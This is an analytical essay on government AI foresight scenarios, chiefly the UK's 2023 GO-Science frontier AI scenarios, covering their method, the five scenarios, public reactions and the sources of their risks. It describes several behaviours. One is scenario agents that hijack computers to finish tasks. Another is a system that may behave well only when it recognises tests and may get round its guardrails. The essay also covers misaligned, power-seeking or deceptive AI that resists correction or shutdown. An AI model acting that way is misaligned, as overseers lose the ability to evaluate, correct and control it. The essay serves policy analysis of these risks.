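# Government foresight scenarios on frontier AI and what they added

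## What are government AI scenarios, and what would count as adding something?

Government AI scenarios are written accounts of how artificial intelligence might develop over the coming years and how it might affect a country. Public bodies publish them in sets, usually of four or five, so that officials can test their plans against each one. They are part of foresight, in which officials study several possible futures in a structured way to test present decisions. *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, a manual for British civil servants from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), gives scenarios and horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change) as examples of foresight tools. GO-Science advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet and runs the British government's central foresight team.

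A scenario is an internally consistent account of one plausible future. Its authors normally publish it alongside contrasting scenarios, without giving it a probability. GO-Science uses the term "critical uncertainties" for factors that matter a great deal to the outcome but that nobody can predict. The simplest method in the GO-Science guide combines two of these, such as whether Britain leads or follows in innovation and whether nations are open or closed to one another, to produce four scenarios. The AI exercises mostly use more than two.

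Officials can use a set of scenarios to check whether a policy would work in different futures, an exercise that foresight teams call a policy stress test. Suppose a government wants to stop people from using AI to design a pathogen. It drafts a law under which any company that trains a very large model must hold a licence and let inspectors test the model before release. In one future, three companies own every model good enough to help with a pathogen, and customers can reach those models only through the companies' own services. The law works because inspectors can test all the models and the companies control access to them. In another future, one of the best models is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. The developer held a licence and the model passed the test, but somebody abroad then downloads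 it and removes its safeguards. The law fails because that person doesn't need a licence to do this. An official who notices this might add a measure that works in both futures, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what their customers order.

Nobody in the example had to say how likely either future was. A forecaster working on the same problem would estimate, say, a 30 per cent chance that an open-weight model reaches the dangerous level by 2028, and people could later check her estimates against what happened. A risk register would have one row for AI-assisted pathogens, with scores for likelihood and impact and the name of the official responsible for managing the risk. A threat assessment would cover which groups intend to make such pathogens and how far they could get with present tools. Threat assessments usually look only a few years ahead and often rely on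 secret intelligence.

### Why leave the probabilities out?

Governments write scenarios about AI, rather than forecasts, mostly because experts disagree so widely. For the UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), GO-Science staff asked experts when artificial general intelligence might arrive (roughly, AI that can match people at most mental tasks, though the experts did not agree on a definition). The answers ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. Earlier surveys, from 2011 to 2022, had given dates between 2040 and 2068 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. GO-Science added that many of the people who expected it soon had a commercial interest in it, while independent experts generally could not see inside the systems. An average of such answers would have very little evidence behind it. GO-Science also doubted quantitative forecasting because it can miss the effects of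 law, public acceptance and several AI systems working in combination.

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, ran into the same difficulty at the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The experts they consulted had low confidence in their own predictions, and the evidence could not rule out either a plateau at about the 2025 level or systems that broadly surpass people by 2030. The paper therefore gives no probabilities. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also omits them, but on the more theoretical ground that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by more data or by calculation.

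That last claim seems too strong. The same document opens with measurements of how fast AI has improved since 2023, and such data ought to make some futures look likelier than others. Judgements of probability also tend to reappear in the surrounding text. The 2023 GO-Science paper called it "almost certain" that the leading models would improve, and reported that many experts thought an existential threat (human extinction or the collapse of society) highly unlikely.

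Omitting probabilities also has drawbacks. A minister who can fund only one programme still has to decide which future to prepare for, and five scenarios of similar length look equally likely whether or not anyone believes they are. A set of scenarios is also hard to prove wrong when its authors expect the real future to mix elements of all of them. The British sets are deliberately gloomy, which does not mean their authors expect things to go badly. The authors left out new UK policies so that officials could test their own, and in 2023 they also excluded largely benign futures.

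### Who writes them

Science advisers, intelligence analysts, intergovernmental bodies and national foresight units all produce this kind of document. The main exercises that bear on AI are:

- March 2021: five scenarios for the world in 2040, with technology as one of four underlying forces, in the seventh edition of the US National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends*.
- October 2023: five scenarios for AI in 2030, in the UK Government paper on future risks.
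- November 2024: ten priority benefits, ten risks and ten policy actions, in the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024).
- February 2025: ten insights about what could shape AI, in Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2025), from the Canadian government's foresight unit.
- April 2025: the five British scenarios of 2023 at full length, in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which carries the date January 2024.
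- February 2026: four scenarios about AI in daily life, in Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026).
- February 2026: four rates of AI progress to 2030, from stalled to accelerating, by Hobbs and colleagues for the OECD.
- June 2026: five rewritten British scenarios for 2030, from the Government Office for Science.

Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, also co-hosted a workshop on AI and national security with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. Cass-Beggs and da Mota summarised the workshop in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

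### Autumn 2023

The first British scenarios came out in the week before the first global summit on AI safety, which Rishi Sunak's government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The government invited ministers, AI companies, academics and civil society groups, and published a discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, to inform the talks. The government used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The main paper covered what those models could do and the harms they might cause, including misuse and loss of control (when people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system).

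It came with two annexes. Annex A was the GO-Science paper with the five scenarios. The other, *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, drew partly on intelligence assessments and is close to a threat assessment in the sense above. GO-Science's full-length scenarios followed as Annex C in April 2025.

The summit's remit probably influenced what the papers covered. According to the UK Government's press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), ministers wanted to focus on loss of control and on misuse by non-state actors, such as cyberattacks and the design of bioweapons. Election disruption, bias, crime and online safety were also on the agenda but were less prominent. Staff at the Government Office for Science did their research quickly, between April and September 2023, and thanked more than 50 experts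 for helping "often with unreasonable deadlines". In the longer version, the office conceded that it may have missed some evidence or perspectives because of the haste.

In the press release, Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, also called Britain the first country in the world to formally summarise the risks of the technology. But in May 2023 Canadian intelligence analysts had compiled the Privy Council Office's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023), after consulting academics, companies and partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs. The inventory was marked "for official use only", so outsiders could not check Donelan's claim at the time. Her claim holds if "formally" means "in public".

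### The AI safety community, and everybody else

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, institutes, laboratory teams and forums focused on catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. Much of their work concerns misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals its developers or operators did not intend. Many others in the community work on bioweapons, cyberattacks or international agreements. Members disagree about how likely disaster is. They publish in blog posts and forum threads as well as in journals, so a fair comparison has to include those posts and threads.

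In its 2023 paper, GO-Science used the phrase "AI safety research" more broadly, to include responsible and trustworthy AI as well as technical tools for assessing and reducing harm. Under that definition, almost any published worry about AI is safety work, so it makes little sense to ask whether officials went beyond it. The narrower definition makes the question answerable, but it shouldn't suggest two separate camps. The discussion paper's eight outside reviewers included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent critic of inflated claims about AI.

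Other fields had their own literature on AI risk. For current risks, GO-Science referred readers to reports including those by the International Monetary Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and OWASP, a software-security foundation. Economists have studied automation and jobs for decades. Security scholars write about arms races, and AI ethics researchers write about bias and automated decisions that affect people's lives.

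In one comic from Policy Horizons Canada's 2026 report, a woman with good credit has applied for 22 flats and been refused instantly each time. Her landlord's AI has marked her down because an "unknown male" visits at night (her brother, who minds her son while she works), and it shares its records with other landlords. Safety forums don't discuss tenants much, but AI ethics researchers do study this sort of harm, so the scenario may be absent from safety work without being new.

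### Four possible additions

The hardest thing for an exercise to add is a risk that nobody had published. To test for this, a searcher looks for a source in any field that was published before the authors finished their research. One clear match shows that the risk was not new. The searcher first has to describe the risk at a sensible level of detail, as a cause, a pathway and a harm, because any story becomes unique with enough detail.

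A failed search proves much less. Suppose a reader is 90 per cent sure beforehand that an earlier source exists, which is plausible when the authors interviewed dozens of specialists, and that her search would find such a source 70 per cent of the time. If she finds nothing, the chance that a source exists is still (0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1), or about 73 per cent. The numbers are invented, but a search can miss a source for ordinary reasons. Another discipline may use a different word for the same risk, a forum post may have vanished, or the document may have been restricted, like the Canadian inventory. Better evidence that the idea was new would be specialists saying they first met it in the government's text, or a thorough earlier survey of AI risks that leaves it out.

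An exercise could also add a new mechanism, or a new combination of known risks. To check for this, the searcher writes out the causal chain and looks for an earlier source that connects the same steps to the same result. The bar has to be fairly high because the scenario method produces combinations mechanically. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 possible worlds. A combination adds something if it changes what an official should do. In the invented example, open weights and a licensing law are both familiar, but it is useful to point out that open weights defeat the law.

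Officials might also add something by ranking known risks differently. According to the OECD (2024) notes of its fifth meeting, an expert group started from 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options and cut each list down to ten. Readers can compare such a list directly with safety researchers' priorities at the same date. Scenario sets are harder to interpret because they give no probabilities, so readers have to infer the weighting from what they include. GO-Science had experts vote for the five scenarios that were most diverse and informative, so a risk may have been given its own scenario for contrast. Stated reasons for a choice are better evidence of weighting than page counts. A different weighting may also be a worse one, which only argument or later events can show.

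Lastly, the scenarios could give official standing and a usable form to ideas that were already in print. Official standing is a matter of degree. GO-Science labelled its scenarios "not a statement of policy", and the National Intelligence Council wrote that *Global Trends* was not the coordinated view of the US intelligence community. Usable form is easier to see. The full British report of 2024 has instructions for stress tests and backcasting, in which officials pick a future they want and work backwards to a plan.

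The text alone can't show whether any of this made a difference to government. Early signs of use came from readers interested in AI safety. A forum post of October 2023, *UK Government publishes "Frontier AI: capabilities and risks" Discussion Paper*, called the paper a pretty good primer on AI risk, though its writer had not read all of it. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, recorded the scenarios for its students as BlueDot Narrated's *Future Risks of Frontier AI*. Both are evidence that the summary was clear, but not that a ministry used it. In 2026 the Government Office for Science reported that departments across government had used its first set, but it was reporting on its own work. A department's own paper that named a scenario and recorded which measure officials changed because of it would be much stronger evidence.

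## How did the UK build its 2023 scenarios, and what do they say?

The Government Office for Science built its first AI scenarios using workshops, the usual method in the British civil service, and general morphological analysis. In the second method, analysts list every combination of outcomes across several factors and remove those that contradict themselves. The team wanted experts' judgement and an orderly way to see how one uncertainty might affect another. More than 70 people from universities, companies and government departments took part in workshops or reviewed drafts.

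### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

The team began by setting aside what it thought fairly safe to assume. In the background of every scenario, frontier models keep improving for a few years and a handful of companies stay at or near the front. Harms such as disinformation get worse, and more everyday services come to rely on machine learning. Desk research and workshops then produced 27 things that seemed important but hard to predict, from whether AI would come to understand the physical world to whether countries would bring chip-making home. The team grouped these into five critical uncertainties:

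- Capability: how general and autonomous AI systems become, and whether they can improve themselves.
- Ownership, access and constraints: who controls the models, who can get hold of them, and how scarce chips, data and money are.
- Safety: whether developers can understand and control their systems, whose values the systems follow, and how far people have put them in charge of things like power plants.
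- Level and distribution of use: how much people and businesses use AI, how much criminals misuse it, who has the skills, and what the public thinks of it all.
- Geopolitical context: whether countries cooperate or fight, and how far they depend on one another's supply chains.

Next, the team wrote two extreme outcomes for 2030 under each heading. At the low end of capability, AI answers requests under human oversight and cannot improve itself. At the high end, it is an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that sets its own goals, acts in the physical world without human input and improves itself. For access, the two extremes are models that a few large companies rent out and models that anyone can run on a local machine. GO-Science acknowledged that the two-way split was "unrealistically binary" but needed it to limit the number of combinations, which still came to 32.

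The team then checked whether each outcome was compatible with every other. Five uncertainties form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, so a full check means answering 40 questions such as "could people use AI heavily if it is unsafe?" Ruling out one combination removes the eight of the 32 worlds that contain it, because the other three uncertainties can still go either way (2³ = 8). Thirteen worlds remained. If the team removed the other 19 only by ruling out combinations, it must have ruled out at least three, because two would remove at most 16. GO-Science did not publish a list of the 19 or its reasons for dropping them.

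Experts voted on the 13 remaining scenarios to help choose a final five that GO-Science described in January 2024 as "sufficiently diverse and interesting". When GO-Science described the same vote in 2026, it replaced "interesting" with "informative". These criteria differ, because a dull continuation of present trends may be what a department most needs to plan for. GO-Science has not said how many people voted or how the ballot worked. The ballot's design matters a little, because diversity is a property of the whole set, and people who vote on scenarios one at a time can't vote for it directly.

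The team wrote the stories only after that. It put back the detail that the two-way split had removed, chose turning points for 2025 that could lead to each world, and added notes on society, the economy, technology and the environment. It also rated how widely each sector would adopt AI, basing the ratings on the stories rather than on any measurement.

### A world that fails the test and one that passes

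GO-Science published the pairs of outcomes that its experts thought fitted together best. The two verdicts below use those pairs to illustrate how the sifting could work, but they are not the team's own.

A team would probably remove a scenario in which the most capable models are unsafe and open to anyone, yet people use them heavily and governments cooperate closely. It contradicts three of the experts' judgements. They linked open access with lower capability, because outsiders catch up when the leaders stall. They linked unsafe AI with low use, because customers don't trust it. They also thought cooperation would be hard if nobody controlled access to the models.

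A team would probably keep a scenario in which progress is slow, models are open, safety is poor, use is low and governments barely cooperate, because these conditions fit together. Slow progress lets open-source developers catch up, widely distributed models are hard to regulate, and unsafe products put customers off.

The UK team used some combinations that went against the experts' advice. The experts had paired very high capability with tight control, and open access with low capability. But the team's first scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, combines very high capability with open access, and AI Disappoints combines low capability with tight control. So the team could keep a surprising combination if somebody could explain how it might come about.

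### The five scenarios

GO-Science rated each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on each uncertainty. A 5 for access means anyone can obtain the leading models.

| Uncertainty | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
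| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI starts with a chip shortage in 2025, when conflict disrupts supplies from a key manufacturer and only the big companies can afford the chips that are left. Open-source developers turn to methods that need less computing power, and engineers who left the big companies over their concentration of power join them. In the late 2020s these developers link several narrow systems into agents that can plan and carry out long tasks. The agents put the task above everything else, and some of them pirate software or hijack other people's computers to finish it. The big companies catch up within weeks, but by then anyone who wants the tools has them. Attackers target infrastructure and public services, and terrorist groups start work on bioweapons. Academics use the same tools to develop vaccines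 and materials for storing energy. A law aimed at the original developers would not cover people who have since adapted the agents.

In AI Disrupts the Workforce, most of the harm comes from systems that work as their operators expect. Data centres and good training data run short, so companies build narrow systems for particular jobs. Inflation keeps labour expensive compared with AI, and employers replace staff. Robots and driverless vehicles collect data that improves later versions. Accountants, IT staff and drivers lose their jobs, while a new class of "AI managers" does well. Protests and strikes follow, but strikes have little force in industries that now need few workers. GO-Science gave this scenario the top score for safety, even though firms in it let AI make decisions about customers without proper checks for bias, and GO-Science had listed biased decisions among the signs of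 less safe AI. The score only makes sense if safety means that a system does what its operator expects.

The problem in the AI "Wild West" scenario is the sheer number of models, which are only moderately capable but come from suppliers in many countries. Anybody can clone a voice or a face. In 2025, add-ons for phishing and identity theft appear on the dark web, and scams multiply until the authorities can't keep up. Authoritarian states sell cheap and useful AI products abroad, some of which turn out to help with espionage. New digital businesses still flourish and make up for some of the jobs lost in fields such as programming. Governments are so busy with the immediate crisis that they never agree on long-term rules.

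Advanced AI on a Knife Edge is the most cheerful of the five scenarios until near the end. After a breakthrough in model design in 2025, AI improves quickly, and shortly before 2030 a large company launches a service that it calls AGI. The system can work on one task for days or weeks, and it passes the agreed safety checks. The economy grows, some employers shorten the working week, and most people are happy to have an AI assistant. But evaluators can't test the system in every use, and they can't tell whether it behaves well in tests only because it recognises them. Some researchers fear that it could get round its guardrails and train itself into something far more capable. The economy depends on the system by then, so pausing it would be painful. The scenario ends in 2030, before it is clear whether those researchers are right.

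GO-Science judged that this scenario has the most potential to end in catastrophe, but scored it 4 out of 5 for safety. The two judgments are compatible if the score reflects the safety measures visibly in place, since the fear in the scenario is that those measures no longer work. Even so, an official who ranked the scenarios by safety score would place this one among the safest.

In AI Disappoints, developers can't make their systems accurate enough. Several big launches are delayed in 2025, investors pull out, and a brief financial crisis follows. Money moves to nuclear fusion and quantum computing, which slows AI further. Safety researchers use the time to make breakthroughs. People still suffer from wrong or biased decisions and from scams, though on a smaller scale, and Britain still has the weak productivity that AI was supposed to fix. Some companies stop telling customers that their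 products contain AI. The table doesn't fit the story well, because open-source developers catch up in the text while access has the most restrictive score.

The October 2023 paper contained shorter versions of all five scenarios, and the later, longer versions are sometimes darker. In the October version of the first scenario, intelligence services learn that terrorists are trying to develop bioweapons. In the longer version, it seems "only a matter of time" before one of the plots succeeds.

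### What the design choices did to the set

The British government takes no new action in any of the five scenarios. GO-Science called this implausible but wanted to leave officials free to test their own policies. The drawback is that no scenario shows British policy causing problems, such as a badly drafted law that drives AI companies abroad. GO-Science partly filled this gap with a separate exercise on shocks, in which officials imagine that a policy they expect to work has failed.

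It excluded favourable futures for a similar reason. Most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action, so a favourable scenario would have implicitly included policy. This omission matters when an official tests a policy such as a rule that delays new models. The rule seems to do little harm in the five troubled scenarios, but the set lacks the future in which delay would do the most harm, where AI would have gone well anyway. The paper does list opportunities under every scenario and separately describes a positive future with better public services and faster science, but an official who wants to test a policy against such a future has to build the scenario herself.

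No scenario scores above 3 for global cooperation either. GO-Science found that more cooperation would help in all five, and recommended it as a "low regret" action, meaning one worth taking whichever scenario occurs. That is probably right, but this set could hardly have shown anything else, because it includes no highly cooperative world in which officials could see how an international agreement might fail or what its drawbacks might be.

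GO-Science attached no probabilities to its five scenarios, but it also wrote ten "wildcards", two for each uncertainty, and described these as possible but not likely by 2030. One is a leak of the leading company's models, and another is a superintelligence that emerges when an AI system repeatedly improves itself. This gives the report a rough ranking, with the wildcards below five scenarios that experts generally felt could happen. GO-Science noted, however, that some experts thought a catastrophic end to one of the five, Knife Edge, was implausible by 2030, while others thought the scenario was worth planning for.

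Because the vote was for variety, the number of final scenarios that share a feature doesn't show how likely the experts thought that feature was. Suppose nine of the 13 surviving worlds had been variations on one theme, with a few companies in control of capable AI, and the other four had been unusual. A voter who wanted variety would choose one or two of the nine and use her remaining votes on the unusual ones. Anyone can get hold of the leading models in two of the five final scenarios, but that doesn't mean the experts thought such a future had a 40 per cent chance.

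### Can recombining known factors reveal an unknown risk?

This is doubtful, because experts and published research supplied all 27 uncertainties, and combining them cannot add a new one. If everyone in 2023 overlooked a property of AI that will matter in 2030, none of the 32 worlds includes it.

The sifting favours familiar futures because it relies on the experts' sense of which conditions are likely to occur together. For example, they thought people would avoid AI they considered unsafe. A team that treated this as a rule would delete every scenario in which people use such AI anyway. The only 2023 scenario with heavy use of AI also has a high safety score, though such a rule may not have caused this.

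Grouping the uncertainties also leaves out many possible worlds. With two outcomes each, 27 uncertainties would give 2²⁷ worlds, or about 134 million, and the team looked at 32. Grouping kept the number manageable, but it assumes that everything under one heading moves together. The high-use extreme, for example, combines heavy use with companies that are open about where they use AI and a public that likes it. The grid therefore excludes a world where people use AI heavily but resent it. The team could restore such a mixture when writing the stories, and came close to doing so in AI Disrupts the Workforce.

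The best reply is that a list of factors doesn't show what happens when they combine. Some of the scenarios do show such effects, including two that are not on the list of 27. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, a chip shortage pushes everyone but the richest companies towards cheaper methods, and they overtake those companies, even though a shortage might be expected to slow AI and protect the richest. In AI Disappoints, which looks like the mildest scenario, weak AI and a bored public give companies a reason to hide the AI in their products, and regulators then struggle to oversee AI that nobody labels.

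This reply is partly right, but people, not the grid, worked out those consequences when they had to explain how a given combination could come about. The grid can help by presenting awkward pairs, such as open access with very high capability, that people then have to explain. This is a reason to keep surprising combinations.

People who need an explanation may also use one they have already read. In the same report, GO-Science discussed a leaked memo of May 2023, supposedly by an engineer at Google DeepMind, which warned that open-source models were catching up fast. So the scenario writers had already read about part of the first scenario. Workshop notes might settle the matter if they showed a consequence that nobody had raised before the grid prompted it, but GO-Science has not published any.

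In 2026 the Government Office for Science wrote that scenarios "expose blind spots". This is easier to believe of a minister who has never thought about open-source models than of the specialists who took part in the workshops. The method seems quite capable of revealing consequences that few people had thought through, but it is very unlikely to reveal a new kind of danger.

### What 32 members of the public thought

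The fuller report has a chapter on a small exercise with the public, run by the research consultancy Thinks with support from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body. Thinks recruited 32 people in three places, with a mix of backgrounds and opinions about AI. Each attended one workshop in person and a second online. They discussed how much weight Britain should give to safety, capability, use and constraints, then read summaries of the five scenarios and talked about their hopes, their fears and who should act.

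The participants wanted AI to be useful, but they agreed that safety measures should be in place before AI became more capable. Their main worries were mass unemployment, more sophisticated crime, unfair distribution of the gains, and the loss of skills and human contact. They expected older people to find retraining hardest. They held government responsible for protecting jobs and policing companies, and supported taxes on the gains from AI to pay for retraining.

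They thought Unpredictable Advanced AI was largely plausible, and some felt it had already begun. They thought AI Disrupts the Workforce was inevitable, though they couldn't see how an economy would grow if so many people had no wages to spend. They found the "Wild West" somewhat plausible if government regulated badly, and it made them feel powerless. They disagreed about whether the Knife Edge scenario could happen, and they expressed fear about it more openly than about the others.

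Participants liked the AI Disappoints scenario best. One said that "society is still here, and jobs are still here". The main risk they saw in it was wasted money, which some were willing to accept. Ministers who hope AI will revive productivity would see this scenario as a failure.

GO-Science acknowledged that the exercise was smaller and quicker than it would have liked. The 32 participants can't represent the country, and they were reacting to deliberately troubling scenarios. The facilitators told them the scenarios were designed that way, and participants had voiced more concern than excitement about AI even before seeing them.

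### The delay before publication

GO-Science twice wrote in its October 2023 paper that a fuller report would appear "shortly". The report is dated January 2024, but officials added it to the UK Government page for the summit papers on 28 April 2025, according to the page's update log, 15 months after its cover date and 18 months after the promise.

No official explanation for the wait appears in the log, the report or the foreword to the 2026 scenarios, where the Government Office for Science mentions both years. A parliamentary answer or a reply to a freedom of information request may contain one. The change of government after the July 2024 general election could account for some of the wait, but that is a guess.

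Outsiders had been able to read the five scenarios since October 2023, but they did not have the scores, the wildcards, the public's views, the details of the method or the instructions for using them. Officials in the departments that had joined the workshops presumably knew more.

The delay also made some of the dates outdated. Each scenario depends on turning points in 2025, which were still in the future at the time of writing, but a third of that year had passed before the public could read about them. The planning template at the back has columns for "now", "next year", 2025, 2027 and 2030. By the day of publication, "next year" was 2026, which is later than the 2025 column that follows it.

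## Where did the risks in the 2023 UK report come from?

Most of the risks in GO-Science's October 2023 paper were already in print, and AI safety researchers had published nearly all of the catastrophic ones. The paper's risk chapter lists eight categories of future risk, three routes to catastrophe, and five capabilities that would make a catastrophe more likely. GO-Science cited sources only for the routes. It based the categories on "the risks evident today" and wrote that experts had pointed out the capabilities. Tracing those two lists requires comparing them with earlier work and looking at whom the office consulted.

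The footnotes make the sources harder to trace. From about note 80 to note 119, the note numbers in the risk chapter are one higher than those of the matching entries in the reference list, both on the web page and in the UK Government PDF of October 2023. As a result, a note on how people might shut down an AI system leads to a paper about editing translations with GPT-4. The note on distraction from present harms leads to a survey of catastrophic risks. The entry above that survey fits much better. It is an article by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who criticize what they call "end-of-humanity hype".

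If you subtract one from each reference number, the sources for the three routes are *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, and *Paths to failure* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong by von Wendt and colleagues. All three have links to the AI safety community. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside worked at the Center for AI Safety, Bucknall was an intern at the Existential Risk Observatory, and *Paths to failure* came out of a research programme called AI Safety Camp.

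### Eight categories and an older scheme

GO-Science expected future risks to fall into these categories:

- new capabilities for malicious people
- misapplication by people who mean no harm
- poor performance at the intended task, such as biased decisions
- unintended results when AI systems interact
- effects on society, politics and the economy
- loss of human control over an autonomous system
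- overreliance that nobody can undo
- public worry that holds back AI's benefits

Safety researchers had already sorted AI risks in much the same way. In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe divided them into misuse, accidents and structural risk, in which AI does damage by changing the conditions in which people act. For example, two rival armies might each buy a system that reacts within seconds, leaving neither with time to check whether an attack is real, even though nobody has misused the systems and neither has malfunctioned. In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) used those three classes and added a fourth for AI agents that pursue the wrong goals.

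Seven of GO-Science's eight categories fit fairly easily into the four classes. The eighth, public worry, does not, because the harm comes from people's reaction to AI.

Kilian and colleagues also used the same method as GO-Science, morphological analysis, but with 14 factors instead of five, which gave more than 15 million combinations. They asked experts to rate the impact and likelihood of each possible outcome. Kilian and both colleagues had posts at the US National Intelligence University, though they wrote in a personal capacity. GO-Science did not cite them, so the resemblance probably comes from shared reading.

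Researchers had written about several of the categories years before the report. Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors covered malicious use at length in 2018, and two of them, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge, later advised GO-Science. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Eric Drexler considered dangers from many interacting AI services in 2019. Bias has a longer history outside the safety community. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published *Bias in Computer Systems* in 1996, and GO-Science took its evidence on bias mostly from fairness researchers and journalists.

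### Three routes to catastrophe

In the misalignment route, a self-improving system acts in the physical world without supervision and pursues "the goal(s) it is set" in a way that harms people. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of this in 1960, writing that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure the purpose they gave it is the one they want.

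Hendrycks and colleagues had a broader idea of how an AI could go wrong. Besides systems that take a flawed objective to extremes, they described systems whose goals drift over time, systems that seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, and systems that only pretend to be under control. GO-Science mentioned power-seeking and deception elsewhere in its paper, but its misalignment route assumes that the AI has the goal its developers set. Training may instead produce a different goal. Kilian and colleagues explained this with an analogy from the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, in which evolution selected humans for genetic fitness but humans pursue pleasure and avoid pain. A developer who wrote a perfect objective would prevent the problem that GO-Science described, but could still end up with an AI that pursues a different goal.

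GO-Science was also more cautious than its LessWrong source. Von Wendt and colleagues, who called their map of possible failures "preliminary and very likely incomplete", assumed from the start that a sufficiently advanced AI would probably be able to get round all human intervention. GO-Science said instead that misalignment would lead to catastrophe only if the system could avoid correction or shutdown. It reported that experts disagreed about whether developers could build a reliable way to switch such a system off.

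In the route called single point of failure, one company pulls ahead in an intense competition. Its model or others built on it end up controlling several key systems, which then fail in unexpected ways. Hendrycks and colleagues blamed competition too, but in their account the race continues. Each company or army cuts safety work and hands decisions to AI because it fears its rivals will do so first. Hendrycks and colleagues thought failure to stop such races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, while GO-Science did not rank its three routes.

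A race with one winner also appears in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which a single project might get far enough ahead to dominate the world. But Bostrom worried mainly about a system that was too effective, whereas GO-Science's system breaks down. The breakdown has a closer precedent outside the safety community. In 2021 the Stanford researchers who coined the term "foundation model" warned that every product built on such a model would inherit its defects. GO-Science made a similar point earlier in its paper about security flaws and bias that could spread from a few closed models. It may have combined the ideas of a single winner and inherited defects itself, or heard the combination from somebody it consulted.

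Overreliance is the easiest risk to trace. Hendrycks and colleagues described a "gradual slide into dependence", in which people hand more and more work to AI because it is convenient, lose the skills to do without it, and lose effective control. GO-Science kept the idea of gradual dependence, but in its version the disaster comes when the systems fail and nobody can manage the consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues considered the loss of skill and control bad even if the systems keep working.

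That is closer to *What failure looks like* (2019), a well-known forum post by Paul Christiano that GO-Science didn't cite. The post described a world so automated that it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems go wrong at about the same time. Christiano reviewed the companion discussion paper, but the idea was common enough by 2023 that GO-Science could have come across it in many places.

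Neither GO-Science nor Hendrycks and colleagues said much about why the dependence would be irreversible. In *What failure looks like is not an existential risk*, a LessWrong thread that replied to Christiano, one writer thought that people who noticed the danger early could simply ban that use of AI, and that if they noticed late, there would be a fight they might win. This objection is good where people can still do the job themselves. It is weaker for a power grid, for example, if the engineers who could run it by hand have retired and a shutdown would itself kill people.

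### What the office left out

The paper that cites Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen barely covers their main argument, which is that AI no more advanced than that of 2022 could be an existential risk factor. They borrowed this concept from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, without being a catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons. In the case of AI, the United States and China may cooperate less on other dangers and take fewer precautions if they believe they are in a race. Technology companies may also become too powerful for governments to regulate. In 2021, when Australia proposed a law to make Facebook pay for news, the company restricted Australian news outlets on its site until the two sides reached an agreement.

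GO-Science made control a condition of any existential threat, although none of the above requires an AI system to control anything. In its account, an AI must first control something important, such as weapons or the financial system, and then defeat attempts to stop it. GO-Science allowed for indirect effects, such as a conflict resulting from the AI's actions, but only after the AI had gained that control.

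As a general rule, this seems wrong. A terrorist group could follow a model's instructions for making a pathogen without the model controlling anything. Hendrycks and colleagues put bioterrorism first in their overview because a single attack could spread around the world before anyone mounted a defence. The summary of the GO-Science paper allows for such a case by including AI that is "misused" among possible existential threats. The matching sentence in the risk chapter omits the word, and none of the three routes starts with a malicious person.

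The companion discussion paper has a nearly identical sentence about control over military or financial systems, but applies it only to loss of control, where it is correct. A reader quoted the paper's sentence in the forum thread *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI”*.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom GO-Science had thanked for her help in 2023, later made an argument similar to Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's. She thought that most discussion of existential risk concentrated on sudden disasters and often neglected the possibility that smaller, connected disruptions could build up until they crossed a critical threshold. The overreliance route is also somewhat gradual, but it still ends with AI in charge of critical systems.

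The lists also contain very little about how AI companies behave. Hendrycks and colleagues devoted a quarter of their scheme to organisational risks, such as a developer that neglects safety research, silences worried staff or lets a model leak. In June 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell published a taxonomy based on who was responsible for a harm and whether they intended it. One of their six types is wilful indifference, in which a company knows that its product is damaging society but carries on because it makes money. GO-Science's categories include malicious people and people who misapply AI without malice, but such a company fits neither category. Competition between firms does appear in the single-point-of-failure route and in some of the scenarios.

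### The off switch

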